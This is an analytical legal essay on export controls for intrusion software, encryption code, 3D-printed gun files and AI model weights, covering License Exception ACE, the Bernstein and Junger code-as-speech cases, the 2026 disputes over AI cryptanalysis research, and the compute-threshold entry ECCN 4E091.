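- They excluded software limited to updates that the system's owner or administrator has authorized, as long as the result is not itself an intrusion tool.

The first change helped people who study malware, since a program is no longer covered just because it communicates with an infected computer. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) had expressed concern for researchers who share the tools used to control botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The change did not help penetration-testing programs, because most of them both command and control exploits.

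BIS put the revised text into US law with an interim rule in October 2021, which drew only 12 comments, and finalized it in May 2022. The rule covers equipment under ECCN 4A005, software under 4D004, and technology for developing intrusion software under 4E001.c. According to BIS's guidance, these entries do not cover common security tools such as port scanners, which look for open connections, packet sniffers, which record network traffic, and vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. The entries also do not cover testing tools that make no attempt to avoid detection.

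### One disclosure under License Exception ACE

By themselves, the new entries would require a license for exports to almost every country, so the interim rule included License Exception ACE. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* sets out its conditions, which depend mostly on who receives the item and how they will use it.

Suppose a tester at a US company finds a flaw in a building-control system made by a private company in China. The tester wants to send the maker three files: a working exploit, a note on how it gets past the system's memory protections, and a program that delivers the exploit to many controllers at once and then commands them. The maker needs the program because it shows how far an attack could spread.

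No entry covers the exploit, so it needs no exception. The note would normally come under 4E001.c, but it is excluded as vulnerability disclosure because the maker is responsible for fixing the flaw and the tester is sending the note for that purpose.

The delivery program is different. The disclosure exclusion in the list applies only to technology, and this is software under 4D004. The tester has to check it against ACE:

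1. ACE is never available for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba. China is not one of them.
2. It is generally unavailable for government users in countries that BIS puts in Country Group D, which includes China. The maker is private and is not acting for the government, so this restriction doesn't apply.
3. Private users in China are also excluded, with some exceptions. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies may receive the program, and so may anyone who receives it for vulnerability disclosure. The maker qualifies on that last ground.
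4. The tester must not know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the program against a system without its owner's permission.

If nothing suggests such a use, the tester can send all three files without applying for a license.

Whether the program needs a license depends on who receives it. A telephone company in which the Chinese state holds 25 percent of the voting shares counts as a government user, so the program would need a license even if the company wanted it only to repair its own network. The exploit and the note still wouldn't need one. A Chinese researcher who had no part in fixing the flaw couldn't receive the program under ACE either, but a private researcher in Germany could, and the sender wouldn't have to show that the purpose was disclosure.

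ACE thus separates attack tools from security tools without relying on any difference in their code. This is reasonable, but it requires exporters to investigate recipients. One company told BIS that this would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, because exporters would first have to check each person's government ties. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register (2022) that exporters would sometimes have to do this, but kept the requirement because, it said, people working for Group D governments could otherwise obtain the tools.

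Many penetration-testing programs encrypt their traffic, and those that do usually fall under an older encryption entry with its own license exception. An exporter could therefore have avoided ACE's ban on unauthorized use by adding encryption to an attack tool. BIS closed this gap in 2022 by applying the same ban to penetration-testing and code-breaking tools exported under the encryption exception.

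### Whether the control was worth having

The best argument for the control is that it gives governments legal power over spyware sellers. Just Security points out that surveillance software takes a lot of labor and fairly extensive supporting systems, so its makers tend to be companies with offices, contracts and customers who need support. A licensing officer can find such a company and ask who the buyer is. Before 2013, a government often had no clear power to stop a sale unless another entry, such as the one for encryption, covered the product. Under the new entries, the seller has to apply for a license, the state can refuse, and selling without one is an offense. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged former FinFisher managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without the necessary license.

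Security researchers mostly accepted that aim. Bratus and colleagues started from the need to protect activists and dissidents. They objected that attackers and defenders use the same knowledge and tools, so a control on the tools also hurts the people who repair systems. Moussouris, then at the bug bounty company HackerOne, told SC Media that the wording would act as a "dragnet" for useful tools. She later told The Parallax that defenders would be unable to share information they needed to analyze flaws and malware. A blog post, *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015), added that governments would gain a way to put pressure on public research and would not have to use it, because researchers who fear prosecution may stay silent.

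Bratus (2015) argues in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy* that the drafters failed to write a technical description that would work without anyone having to judge a person's intentions. The description relies on a program's "standard execution path", which an examiner cannot read from its code. The phrase can only mean the path the developers intended, and in general there is no technical way to establish what they intended. Some attacks use features that work exactly as designed, and the developers say only afterwards that they never meant the features to be used that way. Patches also deliberately change a program's path.

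This criticism of the definition is correct, but the control can still work, because courts and licensing officers routinely judge intent and nobody seriously doubts what a FinFisher server is for. The criticism also explains why the definition is so wide and why the later fixes were exclusions for particular people and purposes.

Bratus and colleagues proposed a replacement, "exfiltration software", which roughly means software that sends out other people's data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the system's user or administrator. The term would cover spyware but not exploits or most research tools. Like ACE, it relies on permission, which depends on people rather than code. It would also miss an attack program that destroys data without sending it anywhere.

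There is little clear evidence of the control's effects. The best-known case of harm is from 2015, before the 2017 exclusions, when Hewlett-Packard withdrew as sponsor of Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers win prizes for demonstrating exploits. It withdrew because Japan's version of the control made handling the exploits legally difficult.

The available figures for the US rule are forecasts. BIS expected 170 additional license applications a year, 50 under the newly created entries and 120 under existing ones. It estimated that another 1,010 shipments under the new entries would qualify for ACE. The law firm DLA Piper (2021) was less optimistic, calling ACE "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow set of transactions. BIS estimated that the paperwork would cost $2,520 a year nationwide, based on 170 forms at about half an hour each and $30 an hour. That estimate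 excludes the work of finding out who a recipient is and whom they work for, which probably costs more.

Researchers still have some reason to complain. Bromley and Brockmann found that companies remain unsure how the entries apply when a tester writes an exploit to check a client's defenses and discloses nothing to a vendor. They say a 2015 British notice is the only national guidance devoted to these entries. The US exclusions require the recipient to be someone responsible for fixing the problem, so they don't cover researchers who exchange exploit-development know-how for general study, unless the researchers intend to publish it.

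On balance, the researchers were right about the 2013 text, and Wassenaar members largely conceded the point when they rewrote it. The present control is worth keeping as a limit on spyware sellers, but it does much less to restrain people who sell exploits or who break into computers for a fee without exporting software.

### An AI model that writes exploits

Suppose a developer trains a general AI model on a wide range of text and code, and it turns out to be good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits for them. The obvious entry to consider is 4D004, which covers software "specially designed" or modified for generating intrusion software. To place the model there, a regulator would have to establish four things:

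1. *The model's exploits are intrusion software.* This is usually true of the useful ones, because an exploit that can't get past modern protections has little value to an attacker.
2. *Writing an exploit counts as "generation".* The entry doesn't limit the method, and the 2017 changes left the word in place. Bratus and colleagues had already raised the issue in 2014 for automatic exploit generation, in which a program searches other software for an exploitable flaw and produces an exploit as proof. They concluded that the control covered such tools, and objected because developers use the results to decide which bugs to fix first.
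3. *The model is software.* The program that runs the model certainly is. Lawyers can argue about the weights, which are numbers and not instructions, but a working copy of the model includes both.
4. *The developer specially designed or modified the model to generate intrusion software.* For a model whose ability came from general training, this is the weak point.

The Commerce Department's test for "specially designed" has the same catch-and-release structure as the State Department's. A regulator could argue that the catch applies because training is a form of development and produced the ability, and the test doesn't require that the developer intended that result. But the model's properties must be "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function, and the skills that let a model exploit a mail server also let it repair one or write a payroll program. Even if the catch applied, the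 developer could rely on the release for general-purpose software if documents from the time of development support it. 4D004 therefore probably does not cover the general model.

A general model becomes a 4D004 item if someone trains it further on a collection of exploits in order to sell it as an attack tool. The new version is "modified" for generating intrusion software, and the product plans would prove it. If a company instead builds an automated attack program around an unmodified general model, the 4D004 item is the program, not the model.

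A model is hard to classify when its developer includes simulated break-ins among thousands of other training exercises and measures the model's ability to write exploits before release. The developer's records would show that it knew about the ability and helped to produce it, but they might also show that the exercises were meant to improve programming in general or to help defenders. Neither the entry nor BIS's guidance settles how much attack training makes a model specially designed for attack.

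A control based on what a tool was developed to do can cover a small model tuned for exploits while leaving out a far more capable general model. The purpose of development is a fair guide to what ordinary software can do, but a poor one for general models, which acquire abilities that nobody specifically built.

BIS's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them is also hard to apply to a model that does both. A conventional scanner that only finds flaws is outside 4D004. But SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that the June 2026 order on two of the company's models arose from a technique that amounted to asking a model to read a codebase and fix its flaws.

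Under the American reading, the intrusion-software entries do not cover an exploit that an AI model writes for a foreign user. But an unpublished explanation of how to develop one may be controlled technology under 4E001.c, unless the user is responsible for fixing the flaw and wants the explanation to do so. A single answer often contains both the code and the explanation, and the provider may know only what the user has typed about their job.

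## When published code or research is treated as arms

If a security researcher in Boston emails an unpublished explanation of how to exploit a flaw to someone in China who has no part in fixing it, the email may need a license under 4E001.c. If the researcher posts the same explanation on a public website, the EAR no longer cover it, and the person in China can read it there. The ITAR have a similar rule for information about weapons. Both rules suit books and scientific papers but are harder to apply to code, because publishing a program does not change what it can do.

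### How publication ends control

The ITAR's definition of technical data excludes information in the "public domain". *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, quotes the definition of "public domain" in full. Information qualifies if someone has published it and the public can generally get it through one of eight channels, including bookstores, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, and university research whose results scientists ordinarily share. Another channel is public release in any form, but only after the responsible government department approves it.

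Under the EAR's version, § 734.7, unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The regulation's examples include posting on a public website and sending a manuscript to a journal's reviewers in the hope of publication. Authors don't have to ask BIS first, except for some encryption software and for files for making guns.

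An engineer who emails an unpublished drawing of a missile nozzle to a friend in Brazil without the State Department's approval breaks the law, but someone who copies the same drawing out of a library book and sends it does not, even though the drawing is equally useful either way. The rule has a practical reason and a constitutional one, and neither depends on the information being harmless. Once anybody can get the drawing, refusing it to one buyer protects nothing. And a requirement to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it takes place, which American courts view with more suspicion than almost any other limit on speech.

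It is less clear who may first make controlled information public. In 2015 the State Department proposed amending the ITAR to exclude technical data released without authorization from the public domain, and it described this as existing law. Stagg, a law firm that wanted to use published examples in talks about the ITAR, sued. The Second Circuit rejected State's reading because the regulations do not require government approval for information already in bookstores and libraries. The court held that combining published facts does not by itself make them controlled again, but changing their technical content does. Because the firm's talks needed no license, the court dismissed its constitutional claims as moot.

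The court did not decide whether an engineer may post unpublished technical data, because the firm planned to repeat what others had already published. Earlier in the case, a district judge had refused an injunction that would have allowed such disclosures, citing "very serious adverse impacts" on national security. The court also did not decide which websites count as publication. The ITAR's eight channels, unlike the EAR's examples, do not mention the internet, and an ordinary posting seems closest to the channel that requires approval.

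State also argued that an expert who combines public data to apply it to a defense article can create new technical data. The court did not address this argument because the firm had no plan to do that. The argument could matter for AI models, which people use to combine scattered public facts into working designs.

### Cryptographers and the munitions list

Encryption tested these rules for more than twenty years. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. Until then, governments had done most of the serious research. The USML covered cryptographic equipment and technical data about it.

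In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its publications and meetings on cryptography might violate the ITAR. Meyer worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US code-breaking and eavesdropping, but he wrote as a private member, and the agency denied prompting the letter. The letter still led researchers to take precautions. Stanford's lawyers doubted that they could protect graduate students as well as a professor, so Hellman presented two students' papers at a symposium that October while the students stood beside him. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the inventors of the RSA cipher held back copies of a paper that *Scientific American* had offered to its readers.

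The government prosecuted none of them. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the ITAR's license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. That year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also narrowed the technical-data rules in *United States v. Edler Industries*, a case about help for a French aerospace company. It held that the rules covered only information significantly and directly related to specific items on the list, and that the exporter must know or have reason to know of the prohibited use. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education proposed that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes, which authors would be free to refuse.

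By the early 1990s, cryptographers published papers fairly freely, and the dispute had moved to software. The U.S. Munitions List (USML) listed encryption software itself as a defense article. The State Department held that the public-domain exclusion covered technical data but not this software, so publishing a description of a cipher could remove it from export controls, but publishing a program that implemented the cipher could not.

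### The book, the disk and the courts

In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department to classify Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included the source code (the human-readable form of a program) for several ciphers. The department replied that the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition. It pointed out that the disk held each program in a separate file, which a user could easily compile into working software. But a foreign reader could create the same files by typing in the code from the book.

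Karn sued, and in March 1996 the federal district court in Washington ruled for the government. It held that the Arms Export Control Act barred it from reviewing the State Department's classification. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protects source code, but held that the control was aimed at what the software could do, not at any idea in it. Such a rule has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and the court held that this one passed. In January 1997, after responsibility for encryption had moved to the Commerce Department, the appeals court sent the case back to the district court without ruling on the constitutional question.

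As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote a cipher called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and discuss it with other scientists. The State Department classified the code as a munition, and Bernstein sued. In April 1996 a district judge in San Francisco held that source code is speech. That December the same judge held that the licensing of encryption software under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it set no firm deadline for decisions and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

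By then, an executive order of November 1996 had moved commercial encryption from the USML to the Commerce list. According to the order, encryption software needed control because of what it could do, regardless of any value it had as information. The Commerce Department therefore did not apply the exclusion for published material to electronic encryption source code, and treated posting it on an open website as an export. Printed code remained free of these controls, so in 1997 the makers of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a set of books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer.

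The San Francisco judge struck down the Commerce version as well, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one. The panel found the licensing rules invalid because they applied to source code in which cryptographers express scientific ideas, gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it did not rule on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. Commerce relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never decided the case. *Bernstein* is still widely cited for the principle that code is speech, but the appellate opinion isn't precedent.

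Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a license, but that he would need one for an electronic copy if the code was controlled software. The district court upheld the rules, reasoning that source code is mainly a functional device. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. The court sent the question of whether the export rules were constitutional back to the district court because Commerce had changed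 them.

Under the January 2000 U.S. export rules, anyone could post publicly available encryption source code without prior review after telling the Commerce Department where it was. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has since dropped the notice requirement for standard cryptography.

*Junger* is therefore the only one of the three cases with an appellate holding on code as speech that still stands. It doesn't settle much, because even when source code is speech, the government may still have room to regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the copyright law involved was aimed at the program's function.

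### Files that print guns

The case for controlling code by what it does is stronger for gun files. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023) traces the dispute to 2012, when Defense Distributed posted files that let people with 3D printers make working plastic firearms or parts. In May 2013, the State Department wrote that the group might have exported technical data without authorization. Defense Distributed took the files down and asked the department for a ruling, and the department decided that some of them fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

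The group sued in 2015. The trial court denied its request for a preliminary injunction, and the appeals court affirmed without ruling on whether the files were speech. In June 2018 the government settled, agreeing to exclude the files temporarily from the USML and approve them for release. In January 2020 State and Commerce published two rules that moved many firearms, and the data for making them, to the Commerce list. A court in Washington State blocked State's part of the change until the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2021.

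The move alone would have let anyone end control of the files by posting them on a public website, because the EAR stops controlling technology once it is posted there. Commerce therefore added an exception, § 734.7(c). A posted file stays under the EAR if it is in an electronic format and ready to go into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism). Anyone who wants to post such a file has to treat the posting as an export and get a license where the rules require one.

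The exception is narrow enough to exclude a gunsmithing manual, or a drawing that a machinist would have to turn into instructions for a machine. As with Karn's disk, the distinction depends on how much work the recipient still has to do. But this time the government wrote the distinction into the publication rule, for one kind of product and one stage of readiness, so exporters can at least tell what the exception covers. The government can't use it to recall copies that people had already downloaded.

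The litigation did not settle whether the control is constitutional. In March 2023 the Texas court dismissed the remaining claims against the State Department, mostly because State no longer regulated the files. Defense Distributed argued that files for automatic weapons were still on the USML, but the court found that claim premature because the group had never asked State to classify any such files.

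### Whether posting model weights ends control

Under the current EAR, posting a model's weights for anyone to download and redistribute removes them from export control. This applies whether the weights are classed as software or technology, because § 734.7 covers both. The short-lived control on model weights that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 also excluded published weights.

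A model that its developer calls open may not qualify as published. Some developers approve each download request, or attach a license that limits who may use the weights or how people may redistribute them. If the developer can turn people away, the weights are not really available to the public. A license that only requires users to credit the developer is unlikely to matter, but one that forbids passing the weights on would probably disqualify them, since § 734.7 allows no restrictions on further dissemination. BIS has not explained how the rule applies to the many licenses in between.

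Publishing a model also doesn't exempt later versions from control. If a contractor privately adapts an open-weight model for a missile seeker, the new weights have never been public. The Second Circuit's rule for documents leads to the same result, because it makes a document controlled again if its technical content changes.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, suggests that § 734.7 gave the company a "plausible out" because the section excludes widely disseminated software. That seems doubtful for a hosted model because its users never receive the weights.

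It is less clear whether the government could do for weights what it did for gun files, by adding an exception that requires developers to get a license before posting certain models. A developer challenging the exception would start with *Junger*. Researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, much as cryptographers exchanged source code. Weights are also a research result, and a paper about a model is hard to check without them. The Harvard essay describes the publication exclusion as writing First Amendment values into the regulations, and an exception for weights would weaken those values.

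The government would reply that people don't read model weights. *Junger* protects source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, whereas a file of billions of numbers means nothing to a person until a computer runs it. Weights are therefore more like object code, on which the *Bernstein* panel expressed no view even before the court withdrew its opinion. They also resemble a gun file that is ready to print, because a user can load them into a free program on a suitable computer and have a working model without understanding how it works. The government could argue that if a gun file can stay under control after it is posted, weights can too.

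The comparison with guns is weaker for general AI models, because a file for printing a receiver only produces a receiver, while a general model translates letters, writes payroll programs and perhaps also writes exploits. A license requirement would therefore restrict a great deal of lawful use to stop a little that is dangerous, which would count against the rule under intermediate scrutiny. The government would have a better chance of defending an exception limited to models that tests had shown to have a specific, dangerous ability, and a much worse chance if it tried to license papers about how to train them.

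Even if a court accepted that the rule was aimed at function, the rule would still require a license to publish. The San Francisco judge objected to the lack of deadlines and court review, and the Export Control Reform Act still exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. The government could respond that a mistake is permanent, because nobody can recall weights after thousands of people have copied them. That argument strongly supports acting before the first posting, but it gives little support for controlling a model afterwards, or for controlling an American model when a Chinese developer has already posted one as capable.

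No court has decided whether model weights are speech, whether posting them under a restrictive license counts as publication, or whether the government may require a license before they are posted. According to the Harvard essay, a complaint filed in Washington on June 23, 2026, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, made the related argument that Anthropic's model is "informational materials", a category that Congress has exempted from some sanctions. That exemption is in the sanctions statute, and the EAR rest on a different one, so a ruling that the model qualifies would not settle what the EAR allow.

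### The dispute over AI and code-breaking

The argument over publishing cryptographic research returned in 2026, because AI models had become good at such research. Publication was routine at first. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a single shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

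Later findings did concern systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had reported the weaknesses to the US government. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. On December 2, the NSA had called for an immediate move to those standards.

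In the same week, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. In the joint statement, the companies do not announce a pause, but say they have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the agency's request. One said Anthropic had been holding off since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request from the administration but found it unclear whether every company had complied.

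The NSA disputes this picture. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on December 8 that the agency was contesting accounts of a requested pause. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), the agency said its work with the companies was meant to protect their research and staff from foreign spies. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, plainly doesn't believe this explanation.

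Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering future rules under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would police them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls it unclear what legal authority the NSA has to impose restrictions. VandeHei compares the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime," but neither VandeHei nor the joint statement cites a statute for that scrutiny.

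A government request doesn't need a statute if the companies agree to it, which makes it harder to challenge than the export controls of the 1990s. Karn and Bernstein each had a State Department letter classifying a particular item, which they could challenge in court. A cryptographer who loses access to an AI model's help today may have nothing to contest except a company's terms of use, and the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. The publication exclusion doesn't help either, because it protects people who publish, and the companies have decided not to.

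Grubbs gives an example of how this can affect outsiders. In December Anthropic barred its customers from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems its security depends on. The ban covers even customers the company has vetted for security work. Anthropic expected it to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but conceded that it might block permitted work, including some number theory. Even at that rate, the ban could block a large share of cryptographers' sessions, since they are a tiny share of users.

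There are serious reasons to withhold such research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Security researchers also normally withhold the details of an attack while people replace the vulnerable system. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

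Stopping research is different from delaying its publication. The joint statement itself cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026) gives the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device proposed by the Clinton administration in 1993, to which government agencies would hold the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. If researchers needed clearances and the government got the first look at their work, they would need its permission to check its designs.

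Goldwasser and Soghoian have the better argument about research, since defenders can't replace a cipher that they don't know is weak. But their argument doesn't require companies to publish every attack immediately. The joint statement's approach, reporting findings promptly while withholding the methods, is easier to defend than a pause. Clearances would also cause trouble inside the companies, which employ many foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, and they could then no longer read it.

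## Defining which AI models to control

Whether posting a model's weights ends control matters only if a control-list entry covers them in the first place. To write such an entry, officials need a feature that exporters can check and that separates dangerous models from harmless ones, as frame rate and detector count do for thermal cameras. They could use the developer's intended purpose, the training data, the amount of training computation, or the finished model's capabilities. They also have to decide which item to control. The United States has written one entry for general AI models, which controlled weights based on training computation, but never enforced it.

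### Purpose, training data and weights

Intended use is a good test for a targeting model built under a missile contract, but a poor one for a general-purpose model. The problem also arises outside the United States. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Wassenaar lists also rely on a "specially designed" test for software, which some states apply more strictly than others. The lists control know-how only if it is "required" for a listed item's controlled performance. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that they would mostly not meet this test, even when the finished model would.

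SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose in the training data. Raw data enables little until someone selects, structures and labels it, and those choices reflect what the developer wants the model to do. If annotators have labelled every tank by type in a set of infrared images, there is little doubt about the purpose. Many arms manufacturers make or commission data sets like this, which makes classification easier. Regulators can also use training data to identify specialized scientific models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the general threshold.

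A general model's training data is a poor guide to the model itself, since two developers could use similar collections of text and code and end up with very different models. SIPRI accepts that controls can't cover every widely applicable data set and model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

A model's weights are a good item to control because a company can secure them. Other developers can often copy or reverse engineer a model's architecture and supporting code, but without trained weights the program produces nonsense. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily. However, every trained model, including a spam filter, has weights, so a control-list entry for weights needs a second feature to identify the dangerous models.

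### ECCN 4E091

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which covered the "parameters" (all the values a model learns in training) of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations (individual steps of arithmetic). By putting the entry in product group E, BIS treated these parameters as technology rather than software.

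BIS called training computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Developers fix a compute budget before training starts, so they know early whether a model will exceed the threshold. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies already stored smaller models worldwide and foreign suppliers also offered them, so controlling those models would have achieved little. It expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make dangerous activities much easier.

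An exporter needed a license to send covered weights to any country, and BIS planned to presume denial for every application because a single leak could be permanent. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. They could receive the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, if the storage site met certain security conditions.

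In one of these conditions, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated weights like goods in a warehouse. Its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required operators to limit how fast data could leave through any interface to the weights, and to add protections if someone could extract the whole file within six months. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second.

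The entry also covered closed models that foreign companies trained abroad. BIS treated a data center as a plant and its advanced chips as a major component, so if the chips were under American export controls, the weights they produced were too. A developer in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model on such chips would have needed permission to send it to a customer in Kenya. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) notes that further training did not exempt a foreign model from the controls. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, did not exempt it either.

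Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time, and judged that the benefits of open models to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for now. A company could also train an open model further in private without triggering the control, unless the extra training used more than the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of a reference figure. The reference figure was unclear because the entry referred to the operations "defined in Note 2" but had two notes with that number. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm commentary, took the figure to mean the operations used to train the most advanced open model.

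Another exclusion let the compute threshold rise as open models improved. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take, using the best published methods, to match the most advanced open model on widely used benchmarks. If someone released an open model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled under 4E091. This is sensible, because there is little point in controlling a model that is no better than one anybody can download. But exporters needed a measure of ability to apply the exclusion, so 4E091 was never purely a compute threshold. They could rely on official guidance or ask BIS to classify the model. ArentFox Schiff predicted difficulties for companies that tried to make the comparison themselves.

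### How the entry ended

Exporters were due to begin complying with the AI diffusion rule on May 15, 2025, but nothing changed for them that day. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and later replace it, and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it.

The formal repeal took another year and a half. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about chips, took effect on November 19, 2026. It removed the Diffusion Rule's regulations and confirmed that the bureau had never enforced them.

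President Trump did not rescind the Diffusion Rule on taking office. Some commentators say he did, perhaps confusing it with the October 2023 executive order, which he revoked on his first day. In January 2025, Wiley thought the new administration's plans were unclear, and ArentFox Schiff didn't expect BIS to change course on AI export controls soon. ECCN 4E091 was still formally in the regulations in June 2026, when the government issued its order on two Anthropic models.

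### Counting the operations

To estimate the operations used in training, multiply three numbers:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. When a model processes a token in training, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. BIS derived the same formula in its notes to 4E091, using a single-layer network.

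Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This is 10 percent below the line. With the same design and a little over 33 trillion tokens, the developer would have crossed it.

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token. A model with two trillion parameters, of which 500 billion are active for any one token, takes about as much computation to train as a 500-billion-parameter model that uses them all. It would stay below the threshold, while a model that uses all of its 600 billion parameters would exceed it, reaching 1.08 × 10^26 operations on the same text.

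The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. ECCN 4E091 counted later training as well as pretraining, but it was less clear about whether to count the computation used to generate the attempts. Suppose the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model generates three trillion tokens of attempts and trains on each token once. Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter.

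| What the developer counts | Total operations | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 × 10^25 | Below the line |
| Pretraining and learning from the attempts | 9.9 × 10^25 | Just below |
| Both of these, and generating the attempts | 1.02 × 10^26 | Above |

The entry required developers to count the operations in every step of training, but not those used to collect training data. A lawyer could describe the attempts as either training or data collection. A separate note required developers to count the work of generating unpublished data when more than a tenth of the training operations used data from a single model. In this example, the share is about 9 percent, which is below that threshold. Whether the model needed a license would therefore depend on an unsettled reading of a technical note.

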